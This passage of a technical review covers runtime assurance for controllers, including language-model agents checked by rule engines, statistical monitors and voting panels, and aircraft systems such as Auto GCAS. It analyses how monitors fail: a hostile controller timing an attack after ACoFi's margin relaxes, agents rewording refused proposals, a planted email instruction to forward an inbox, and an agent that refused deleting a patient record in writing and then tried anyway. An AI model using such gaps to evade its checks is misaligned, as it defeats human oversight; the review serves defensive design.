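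Suppose the road ahead is either dry or icy, and taking the next bend at full speed is safe only if it is dry. The module has to decide from its sensor readings. Let α be the module's risk, the probability that it certifies an unsafe command on ice. Let β be its missed usefulness, the probability that it does not certify full speed when the road is dry. The third quantity, δ, measures how well the readings distinguish the two roads. It is 0 if they give no information and 1 if they always reveal the answer. The theorem says that

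α + β + δ ≥ 1.

On ice, full speed is unsafe, so the module certifies it with probability at most α. By the definition of δ, changing the road from icy to dry can change the probability of any decision based on the readings by at most δ. On a dry road, the module therefore certifies full speed with probability at most α + δ. This probability is 1 − β, which proves the inequality.

With a risk of 0.01 and a distinguishability δ of 0.1, the module can allow full speed on a dry road at most 11% of the time. At that δ, someone using the same readings to guess between two equally likely roads would be right at most 55% of the time. To allow full speed on 95% of dry roads at the same risk, the module needs a δ of at least 0.94, which is enough to guess right 97% of the time.

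Taking more readings can increase δ, but often slowly. If the readings have normally distributed noise and ice shifts each one by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, δ after n independent readings is at most 0.05√n, so reaching 0.94 would take at least 354 readings. If ice does not affect the readings, taking more of them will not help. Al-Eryani's sensor attack deliberately creates this situation by making a safe and a dangerous plant produce identical readings.

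Wan and colleagues describe three ways to operate safely despite the theorem, none of which requires the module to work out which state is real:

1. **Rule out the dangerous state in advance.** The operator could allow the car to drive only in weather too warm for ice.
2. **Use commands that are safe in both states.** The car could take every bend slowly enough for ice.
3. **Hand over to the fallback.** If no proposed command is safe in both states, the fallback takes control.

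The third option works only if the fallback is safe on both roads, since braking hard in a bend may be the wrong response to ice. An operator can also choose to accept a higher risk, but this weakens the module's guarantee. Better sensors increase δ, which relaxes the limit itself.

### Learned checks that adjust their own margin

Engineers may be unable to calculate a safe set for a plant with camera images as its input. They can instead train a neural network to predict a safety value for each command, and accept commands that score above a threshold. The network will make mistakes, especially in situations that were rare in its training data, so a fixed threshold may be too low in some cases and needlessly high in others.

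*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that adjusts the threshold during operation. ACoFi is based on conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to decide how much margin to add to its next prediction. After each step, ACoFi compares the safety value it predicted with a value calculated from the new observation. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin, ACoFi counts an error and becomes more cautious. Otherwise, it becomes slightly less cautious.

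The designer chooses a target error rate, and the method guarantees that the average error rate approaches this target over a long run. One of the experiments used a target of 20% and an adjustment rate of 0.05. With these settings and a starting value of 20%, the average error rate over 1,000 steps can exceed the target by at most about two percentage points.

This guarantee is much weaker than the ones above. Because it covers only an average, the errors could all come during one dangerous manoeuvre. The errors are also measured against the network's own next assessment, so if the network consistently mistakes an obstacle for open road, the method may not detect the mistake until the car is very close. Finally, the fallback is an unverified learned policy. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft" for reasons like these.

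The method reduced the number of unsafe steps in a simulated car task with fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counted as unsafe if the learned safety value was below zero.

| Method | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller alone | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
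| ACoFi, 50% target | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, 10% target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With a 10% target, ACoFi allowed one-seventh as many unsafe steps as a filter with a fixed threshold, and used the fallback only slightly more. But the car reached only about one goal with either filter, compared with about five or six without one.

Huriot and colleagues trained the network on data from the advanced controller driving alone. They found that the network's safety values were wrong in some of the new states the car reaches once a filter starts overriding that controller. Any check calibrated on one controller has this problem. Suppose a check wrongly approves 0.5% of gentle steering commands and 40% of sharp swerves. If the controller swerves once in a hundred commands, the check's error rate is 0.9%, which meets a 1% requirement. The same check has an error rate of about 20% with a new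 controller that swerves half the time.

For the same reason, Wan and colleagues say that conformal calibration on one controller's runs does not by itself meet their theorem's requirement for a range of states that is reliable for every controller. A range calculated from known limits on the sensor noise does meet it, because those limits do not depend on the controller's commands.

ACoFi can adapt to a new controller only after errors have occurred, and a hostile controller could exploit that delay. With a 20% target and an adjustment rate of 0.05, 81 steps without an error are enough to reduce the extra margin from its starting level to zero. The controller could behave well for that long and then propose a command that the network misjudges.

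## When the controller is a language model

A language model can serve as the advanced controller. Its commands may be driving plans, settings for industrial equipment, or software actions such as sending an email. A language model used this way is called an agent. Each action it requests from another program is a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and details such as an email's recipient.

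Simplex can route commands the same way when the controller is a language model. If an agent can affect the outside world only through tool calls, a decision module between the agent and its tools can check every call without knowing how the model chose it.

The decision module should judge the model's tool calls, not what the model writes about them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven models access to local files and asked them to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the agent refused, calling the request unethical and illegal, but then read the patient database several times and tried to run code that would delete the record. Several other models behaved similarly. The study had only four tasks and its models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but it shows that a model can refuse a dangerous action in writing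 and then attempt it.

### What does not carry over

Four numbers describe the state of a pendulum. The state of a company's computer system is much harder to define, because it includes facts such as which files are the only copies and who depends on them. Even in a vehicle, a module that uses concepts such as "pedestrian ahead" relies on a neural network to detect them in images. Zheng and colleagues want such networks to pass on their uncertainty and to output "unknown" when necessary, so that later components do not treat a guess as a fact.

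There may also be no accurate model of the plant. A module can calculate where a car will be one second from now, but not what a customer will do after reading an email.

Whether a command is harmful can depend on its context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that must free disk space for a database. It finds a folder of "active" backups, misunderstands the label and deletes the contents. The command is valid, the agent has permission to delete files, and the same command would be routine in another folder, but these were the only copies from which anyone could restore the database.

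Finally, some actions have no fallback. A driver who accelerates too much can brake, but nobody can unsend a message that someone has read. Such an action is "recoverable" only if its result would be acceptable even if permanent. Designers can sometimes create a fallback by delaying the irreversible part, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or moving deleted files to a folder from which users can restore them.

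Software is easier to protect than a moving car in one respect, because the car needs a new command at every step, while most data stays the same when the decision module refuses a call. If a rule about the data holds now and only approved calls can change that data, the rule still holds after a refusal. Doing nothing then serves as the baseline controller, and the module only has to check the state right after the call. Doing nothing no longer works as a baseline when something gets worse with time, such as an unpaid bill or a stove that a household robot has left on.

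### A driving model under a Simplex monitor

*Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a Simplex monitor to LMDrive, a vision-language-action model that plans a path from camera images, laser scans and written instructions. The model drove 16 simulated routes in eight towns, each route five times.

The monitor had two rules. If the route required a turn at the next junction, the end of the planned path had to lie at least 20 degrees to the correct side. If the throttle was on, the vehicle had to start moving within 1.5 seconds. Breaking either rule would hand control to the simulator's own rule-based driver for at least a second. The first rule compares the path with the meaning of the instruction, which a check on distances alone cannot do.

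The researchers also tested two changes to the model. Extra training on ranked driving choices did not change the average score. The other change was richer text that linked each instruction to the relevant hazards, such as a warning to let a pedestrian cross before turning left. The table shows the results for the model with extra training. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, and an infraction score of 1 means no infractions.

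| Setup | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32.49 | 44.9% | 0.754 |
| With direction monitor | 33.17 | 44.5% | 0.787 |
| With collision-time monitor | 22.02 | 33.7% | 0.658 |
| With richer text | 40.45 | 51.9% | 0.789 |
| With richer text and direction monitor | 35.74 | 48.6% | 0.754 |

The direction monitor seemed to cancel more than half the benefit of the richer text, even though it never intervened. The model broke neither rule in 96 logged runs, but it completed less than half of the route on average, so the rules evidently did not cover whatever kept it from finishing.

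Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a different part of the monitor, which always limited steering to 80% of its range and throttle to 90%. They argue that the model steered harder to avoid hazards when it had the richer text, and that the steering limit cut these manoeuvres short. This is plausible, but none of their ten setups combined the richer text with a monitor that lacked the limits. The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores also overlap slightly (36.7 to 44.2 and 34.4 to 37.1), so the drop does not meet the paper's standard for a clear difference.

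If the explanation is right, the mistake was to alter commands without checking the altered versions. A swerve at full lock may miss an obstacle that a swerve at 80% of full lock would hit, so a decision module has to check any altered command before sending it, even if it has already checked the original.

The collision-time monitor braked hard whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at current speeds. It raised so many false alarms that the vehicle kept stopping and restarting until the simulator ended the run. Li and colleagues describe their direction monitor as a heuristic filter, not a formal guarantee.

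### Checking that the mission can still succeed

A driving plan can be safe at every moment and still fail. Suppose a vehicle has enough fuel for 10 kilometres and is 9 kilometres from its goal by road. A 2-kilometre detour that returns to the same place breaks no traffic rule, but it leaves the vehicle with too little fuel to reach the goal.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extend the check to cover such cases. Their module knows the required checkpoints, the goal, the restricted areas and the remaining budget. It predicts the vehicle's state x and the mission's progress z for H steps under the proposed command, and accepts the command if

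(x, z) is in S_p ∩ S_m at every predicted step.

S_p contains the states in which the vehicle keeps a safe distance from other vehicles and the edge of the road. S_m contains those from which it can still complete the mission.

The module was tested in a driving simulator, where the planner was made to issue faulty commands, such as one that skipped a checkpoint. Each method had 108 runs.

| Check | Missions completed | Mission faults detected |
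|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Current state of the mission | 44% | 41% |
| Predicted vehicle and mission | 73% | 59% |

The check on the current state of the mission detected many faults but saved no missions overall, because it often acted too late. With the predictive check, the share of missions completed rose from 52% with one step of prediction to 72% with four and 73% with eight. Longer predictions could also cause more unnecessary refusals, but the test of this seems to have used only six runs per setting, too few to show a trend.

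In all 30 failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback, which keeps to its lane and slows down, took over but the mission still failed. In 24 of them, the vehicle also broke a safety limit. These failures show a gap in the design. The module predicts what happens if the proposed command continues, but it does not simulate the fallback. It can therefore accept a command after which the fallback can no longer keep the vehicle safe, which the original Simplex check is meant to prevent.

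Most of the commands came from a rule-based planner. In a smaller test with a neural network that had learned to drive by trial and error, the module raised the success rate from 28% to 75%. Tsai and Hariri did not test a language model, but their module could check plans from one in the same way, as long as someone can state the mission as precisely as a list of checkpoints and a fuel limit.

### Industrial advice that must pass every gate

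A language model that advises the operators of a chemical plant can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend a dangerous response. For example, it may recognise that a reactor has lost its cooling but propose an action based on readings from a suspect flow sensor. The white paper *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, August 2026) therefore sets out a way to evaluate the proposed action separately from the diagnosis.

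The model's answer becomes a structured record that includes the action, the evidence for it, the authority under which the model is acting and a way to recover if the action fails. The record then has to pass five gates:

| Gate | What the record must show |
|---|---|
| T0 | It is complete and consistent with the plant's safety file |
| T1 | Its evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant's state |
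| T2 | It understands the hazard well enough to justify the action |
| T3 | The model has the authority to propose the action, and the procedure allows it |
| T4 | The predicted physical consequences stay within limits for a set time |

A record that fails any gate gets no overall score. A record that passes them all gets a weighted average of five marks, for evidence (15%), understanding (15%), admissibility (20%), consequences (30%) and usefulness (20%). The gates prevent good marks elsewhere from making up for a forbidden action, which could otherwise score 0.8 with full marks for everything except admissibility.

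The plant's engineers set the model's authority, which ranges from advising to proposing actions within fixed limits. The model cannot widen its own authority by claiming an emergency. The engineers also set T4's time horizon, so the model cannot hide delayed harm by choosing a shorter one. Holding, checking a reading and escalating to a human all count as valid actions, and in one distillation-column case the model has to escalate.

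The first release of ADMITBench covers that column and a stirred-tank reactor. It offers a detailed design for a check but reports no scores for any model, so it gives no evidence yet of how often models' proposals would pass. Misra and colleagues list tests of leading models as a next step, and they say the benchmark is an offline test without the guarantees of a Simplex system. A programme applies the rules the same way every time, but people wrote them, and a mistake in a plant's file would consistently produce the wrong verdict.

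### Fixed rules on tool calls

For software agents, the closest equivalent of the original decision module is a program that compares each tool call with written rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a system in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A user can then send money to a son called Bob without interruption, but must approve a transfer to a colleague called Bob. The rule works only if the list of family members is correct.

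AgentSpec stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions in one test and every hazardous action in another with simulated household robots, adding only milliseconds per check. But an action that triggers no rule goes ahead, so whoever writes the rules has to foresee each danger. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household robots, about 96% of the actions flagged by those rules were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazardous actions. When a rule is triggered, one of the available responses is to ask a language model to review the plan, which makes the decision depend on an unverified component again.

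*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reverses the default and blocks any call the rules do not allow. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together, compares each revision with the current rules. If every call the new rules allow was already allowed, the revision takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

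Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the agent needs approval for new permissions to read those emails and post a message. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, a revision that limits messages to that account takes effect automatically. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. Even if the model that drafts the rules produces a revision that allows this, sending email would be a new permission, which the approver can refuse.

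Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval. The proof does not show that the allowed calls are harmless, since a message to the right account can still contain something damaging. The guarantee also offers little protection if the operator sets every addition to be approved automatically. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark. On AgentDojo, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

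*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, and that automatic revisions depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver addresses the second objection for revisions that add permissions, provided the approver is careful, but it cannot verify that the first set of rules was right.

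Rules on single calls can also miss harm that several calls cause together. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, handles this with a design called Agentic Redux. The agents only propose changes, and a central program that sees all the shared data makes a change only if every stated rule still holds afterwards. Sterling proves that the rules always hold, whatever the agents propose. But if someone sets the wrong budget, the program will enforce it.

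### Predicting where an agent is heading

Fixed rules often react only when a violation is close. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the danger earlier, from records of an agent's past behavior. An expert picks the facts that matter. For a household robot, these might include whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The system then counts how often the agent moves from one combination of facts to another, and uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe.

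Suppose the robot is away from the kitchen with the stove on. In each period, it has a 30% chance of coming back and turning the stove off, a 5% chance of reaching the ten-minute safety limit, and a 65% chance of staying away without reaching the limit. The probability that it turns the stove off in time is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%.

If the operator requires at least 90%, the system intervenes by stopping the task or adding a warning to the model's instructions. The table shows results for a simulated household robot running on GPT-4o mini.

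| Response | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at the 50% threshold. But the model can ignore a warning, so a warning does not enforce anything. Stopping at the 90% threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs but also prevented most of the useful work.

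The method can guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the calculated probability is within 10 percentage points of the true one. For the property the monitor checks, this requires between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 per task, so their results are measurements without that guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects the agent's future behaviour.

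Another weakness is that ProbGuard's predictions of what the agent will do next are specific to that agent. If an operator replaces the language model, ProbGuard's frequencies still describe the old agent. A Simplex module checks whether the fallback could keep the plant safe, and the result does not depend on the controller.

### Votes by several models

Some harm is hard to express as a rule, so He and Yu ask a panel of language models to judge each proposed change to a cloud computing system. The models have different makers and roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. Each model receives the proposal, the evidence for it and a read-only copy of the relevant data, then signs a vote. A small program called the gate carries out the change only if it has valid votes from the correct panel. Some specialists can veto a change on their own.

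Riskier changes need larger panels and stronger agreement. The basic risk score is

max(B × P, γI, λD),

where B is how much of the system the change affects, P how much privilege it needs, I how irreversible it is and D how sensitive the data is. All four range from 0 to 1, and γ and λ are weights. Because the formula takes the maximum instead of an average, permanently deleting one small file can get a high score even though it affects little else. Panels had two, four or seven models, and the median decision took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, which is acceptable for many cloud changes but far too slow for steering a car.

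He and Yu tested the system on synthetic scenarios, with 120 unsafe changes that they tried five times each:

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of different models wrongly approved about two of the 600 unsafe proposals. The comparison with fixed rules is less informative than it looks because the rules saw only the structured request, while the panel also saw the evidence. He and Yu used fixed tests on the full data to label the changes safe or unsafe, and two people then checked the labels. A program with the same data could therefore have made most of these judgements without a language model. For example, it could refuse to delete the last working backup if it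 had a reliable list of backups.

The five software systems differ in what they trust and in what their evidence supports:

| System | What has to be trusted | Basis of the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The rules and the data they use | Measured |
| Progent | The first rules, the checker, the solver and the approver | Proved that permissions never grow without approval; attack rates measured |
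| Agentic Redux | The central program and the stated rules | Proved that the stated rules hold |
| ProbGuard | The chosen facts, the recorded behaviour and the response to an alarm | Statistical in principle; only measured in the tests |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | The gate, its keys and the panel's judgement | Proof sketch that no change goes ahead without valid votes; safety of approved changes measured |

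### Why a second language model is a weaker judge

Sha's argument for Simplex depends on a checker simple enough to verify. If a second language model does the checking, the system's safety depends on a component as hard to verify as the first. A gate that relies on a panel of models can confirm that the panel voted, but not that its decision was right. Sterling criticises designs that let a language model's opinion decide whether a change goes ahead, with no consequence when the opinion is wrong.

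The judge can also fail for the same reason as the agent. Both may read the same misleading log file or the same planted instruction to approve the change. Suppose four judges each wrongly approve 18.5% of unsafe changes, and a change passes only if all four approve it. The panel would pass 0.12% of unsafe changes if the judges' errors were independent, but 18.5% if they always made the same mistakes. In He and Yu's simulations, the varied panel's rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with unrelated errors to 8.4% with fully correlated ones. The panel of copies, which used a small, fast model, did no better than a single model reviewing its own work.

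Even a low measured error rate is a much weaker guarantee than a proof. If an agent proposes ten unsafe changes a day and the panel approves one in 300, an unsafe change goes ahead about once a month. An agent that keeps rewording refused proposals can get them approved more often, and an update to any of the models can change the error rate.

A language model can still help with the checking if it can only add refusals. A fixed check first rejects every call that breaks a stated rule, and the model may then reject remaining calls based on what they mean. It might notice that a message to an approved address contains a password. If the model is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it, the fixed rules still hold, provided that refusing a call is safe.

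## Verifying the decision module and using it in aircraft

A Simplex design lets engineers leave the advanced controller unverified, but a mistake in the decision module can void the safety guarantee. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center have produced the reusable proof that Sha wanted, at least for the switching logic. The US Air Force has used a module of this kind since 2014, with human pilots as the untrusted controllers.

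### Proving the switching logic once

Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, describe Simplex as a hybrid program, a notation for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They wrote it in PVS, a theorem prover, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Let α be the plant under the advanced controller, β the plant under the baseline controller, and M the condition for letting the advanced controller drive. The whole system is then

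((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; β))*

The question mark means a test, the semicolon means "then", ∪ means a choice, and the star means any number of repetitions. The advanced controller controls the plant if M is true, and the baseline controller does if M is false. The m around α is a monitor that tests M at least once every τ seconds. Between tests, the advanced controller can do whatever the plant physically allows.

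Let S be the safety rule. The user also chooses a handover condition G, which describes states from which the baseline controller can keep the plant safe. The NASA team proved in PVS that S always holds, whatever α and β are, if the user can prove three things about the particular system:

1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
2. If the advanced controller takes over when S and M are true, then S stays true while it drives, and M or G is true whenever it stops.
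3. If the baseline controller takes over when G is true, S stays true for as long as it drives.

The second condition ensures that G is true whenever the test of M fails, as the baseline controller requires. A run may end at any instant, so the proof also covers the moments between tests.

The second condition is usually the hardest to prove because it concerns the untrusted controller. Slagel and colleagues illustrate this condition with a vehicle that must stop before a wall. Their advanced controller is an unspecified function that returns an acceleration, and the proof assumes only that this acceleration never exceeds a stated maximum. The engine can enforce that limit whatever the controller does.

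The same method works for the car in the earlier examples. S is x ≤ 0, and G is h ≥ 0, where h is twice the gap that an emergency stop would leave. In τ seconds of full throttle, h falls by 4vτ + 2τ². While the car is moving towards the wall, M therefore has to be

h ≥ 4vτ + 2τ².

At 1.9 metres per second, a module that tests the state a hundred times a second can wait until an emergency stop would leave a gap of only 4 centimetres. The gap has to be 39 centimetres with ten tests a second, and 2.15 metres with two. Slagel and colleagues report finding their own limit on the time between tests by attempting the proof.

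One formula printed for their vehicle seems to be wrong, since it subtracts a time from a speed. With a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and two metres of room, the printed M would let the vehicle cross the starting line at 1.41 metres per second and accelerate for another 1.41 seconds, travelling three metres. The error is presumably in the article and not in the machine-checked proof, but the proof would not apply to a real module that used the printed formula.

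The framework tests the plant's state, not each proposed command. It also doesn't specify when the advanced controller regains control, although users can add a rule for this. The proof covers only a mathematical description, so engineers still have to show that the module's code matches it and that the sensors and plant model are good enough. Slagel and colleagues explicitly set aside the difficulties of industrial use.

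An aircraft may need several decision modules. Hobbs and colleagues describe nested designs, with one module each for stability, guidance, the planned route and the mission. In a project for the Air Force Research Laboratory around 2014, the engineering company Barron Associates planned to verify a similar stack using contracts between the layers. For example, the stability layer would guarantee that the aircraft follows commands accurately if the layer's inputs are valid. The layer above would rely on this to guarantee that the aircraft stays clear of hazards. An automated tool would then check that the contracts were compatible. The entries for the mission layer, where success is much harder to define than it is for the stability layer, were still marked "TBD".

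### A module that overrules fighter pilots

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that the pilot, who was from an allied country, met the system's test engineers that August.

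Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with a pilot as the advanced controller. An appendix to ASTM's run-time assurance standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the pilot the "unassured function". It treats a licence as some evidence of competence, but notes that a pilot may still become disoriented or pass out.

In its rollout check, the system repeatedly predicts the path of its one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull, and compares that path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the terrain or the buffer, the system takes over until the aircraft is on course to clear the ground. The check starts from the aircraft's current state, so it does not judge each stick movement separately.

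Engineers can verify a single fixed manoeuvre in advance, and it needs little computing power. Pilots also trusted this manoeuvre because it matched their training. But a check based on one fallback leaves out other escapes, such as turning along a valley. The corresponding system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres.

### Why preventing collisions came last

The developers ranked the requirements for Auto GCAS in an order that may look backwards:

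| Priority | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | Never start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed or after a supporting system has failed; let the pilot interrupt |
| 2 | Do not interfere | Never start a recovery during a landing; let the pilot switch the system off |
| 3 | Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain and its buffer |

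Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. The order also leaves deliberate gaps in the protection. An aircraft flying too slowly for the manoeuvre gets a warning instead of a recovery.

Some of the gaps exist to protect against faults in the system itself. If the navigation unit wrongly reported that the aircraft was upside down, a recovery maneuver could roll it over and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore runs integrity tests on its hardware and software and does not intervene if something it depends on has failed.

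The off switch is a bypass by the standards of Anderson's reference monitor. It is easier to justify when the controller is a pilot who wants to survive and may have information the system lacks, such as that the terrain map is wrong. An untrusted AI controller should have no access to such a switch.

Pilots would use the switch if the system annoyed them, so the developers needed to know how late it had to start a recovery for pilots not to object. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre felt. The researchers measured the time left before a recovery would graze the ground, and settled on 1.5 seconds. An attentive pilot would normally have pulled up before then, so a system that waits that long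 seldom interrupts one.

In the 2016 dive, the aircraft lost more than 900 feet a second on average. At that rate, the 1.5-second wait uses up at least 1,350 feet. Pilots can also choose a mode for flying low, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection than the normal mode.

One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision to avoid, would probably make pilots switch the system off. A rough calculation shows why the developers took false alarms so seriously. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 collisions with the ground. If a tenth of pilots flew with it switched off, that would fall to about 88%. A less sensitive version that prevented only 90% would save more lives if every pilot left it on.

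### The record so far

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AFRL had earlier counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. The system has also been on the F-35 since 2019. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that engineers are still expanding and upgrading it.

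These saves are strong evidence that a simple module can rescue an aircraft from a failed controller in ordinary service. They are weaker evidence about controllers that fail in unfamiliar ways, because pilots who pass out or become disoriented tend to cause a few well-known kinds of accident, and the developers designed the system around those. A count of saves also leaves out any collisions the system failed to prevent.

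Extending the protection to mid-air collisions has proved harder, although the algorithm performed well. The integrated system that handles both dangers completed a successful flight test programme in 2017. According to AFRL's earlier account, it could not enter service because the aircraft had no suitable encrypted data link for exchanging positions.

### Flights with an AI at the controls

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the hazards of letting a neural network fly one of two aircraft in formation behind a run-time assurance module. The module would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area, while a safety pilot stood ready to take over. The plan also included flights with a scripted controller in place of the network, to test the module separately. This is sensible because a good network might never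 test the module, and a script can drive the aircraft towards a limit on purpose.

In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, let AI agents fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems, but some differences between the flights and the simulations. In September 2023, an AI flew the aircraft in close combat manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot.

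The safety layer was much older than the AI. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. The design is therefore latched, with a person as the final fallback. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that all the AI tests counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

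The arrangement let the engineers change the AI quickly. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The school did not change the safety trips. In the combat tests, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI.

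The safety layer may still have intervened, because the automatic trips are separate from the pilots' switch and Kohler doesn't say how many there were. The flights show that an unverified AI can fly hard manoeuvres without an accident with an older safety layer in place, but they don't show how many accidents the layer prevented.

A later experiment on the same aircraft tested the safety layer directly, but with a human pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a module called Guardrails that blends the pilot's command with a recovery manoeuvre. The module simulates the recovery from the current state and calculates both the smallest margin to any limit along the path and the margin by which the path ends inside the backup set. The smaller of these two margins determines the recovery's share of the command. That share is zero when the aircraft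 is far from every limit and rises to 100% at the edge of the safe region.

The team chose blending partly because it takes less computing time. The usual filter requires calculating how the margin would change with every variable in the aircraft's state, which takes too long for a detailed aircraft model, while Guardrails needs only the margin itself.

Over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position, separately and in combination. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the limits in all 14 tests. This is modest statistical evidence, because even if the tests were independent and equally difficult, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19% per test, with 95% confidence. The experiment is valuable because a real aircraft behaved as the theory predicted while the pilot was trying to defeat the module.

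Singletary and colleagues say that Guardrails can also supervise an AI, but they did not fly it with one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports a simulation of the X-62A in which a neural network's commands passed through a related filter. No published flight described here combined the two hardest conditions, an AI controller and deliberate attempts to break the limits.

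In February 2026, AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relayed a report that an AI on the X-62A had evaded a simulated missile. By July, six modified F-16s were flying with autonomy software in a programme called VENOM, according to Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026). The software sits on top of the aircraft's unchanged core avionics. A pilot handles take-off and can override the software at any time.

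### What the ASTM standard requires

Civil aircraft need a regulator's approval, and the ASTM standard F3269 is meant to help designers get it. ASTM, an international standards organisation, first published the standard in 2017. The current edition, F3269-21, dates from 2021, and the Japanese Standards Association still listed it in 2026. ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft but says parts of it may also suit crewed ones.

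The standard divides the decision module into a safety monitor, which chooses the controller that should be in control, and a switch, which carries out that choice. It adds an input manager to check sensor data before the other trusted parts use it. In the standard's terminology, the advanced controller is the "complex function" and the baseline controller is the "recovery function". A human may fill either role.

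Designers must develop every trusted part to the level of rigour the aircraft's safety assessment requires. They must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when the aircraft switches between controllers, and detect failures in the trusted parts. The switch must always have exactly one source of commands.

Another requirement is to calculate where the protection works. If D₁, D₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each recovery function works, and E₁, E₂ and so on are those in which each monitor works, the coverage is

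(D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …) ∩ (E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ …).

Suppose the only recovery works above 200 knots and the only monitor works over mapped terrain. The aircraft may then rely on the system only when flying faster than 200 knots over mapped terrain. Since an untrusted controller could fly the aircraft out of this region, the module also has to treat the edge of the region as a limit.

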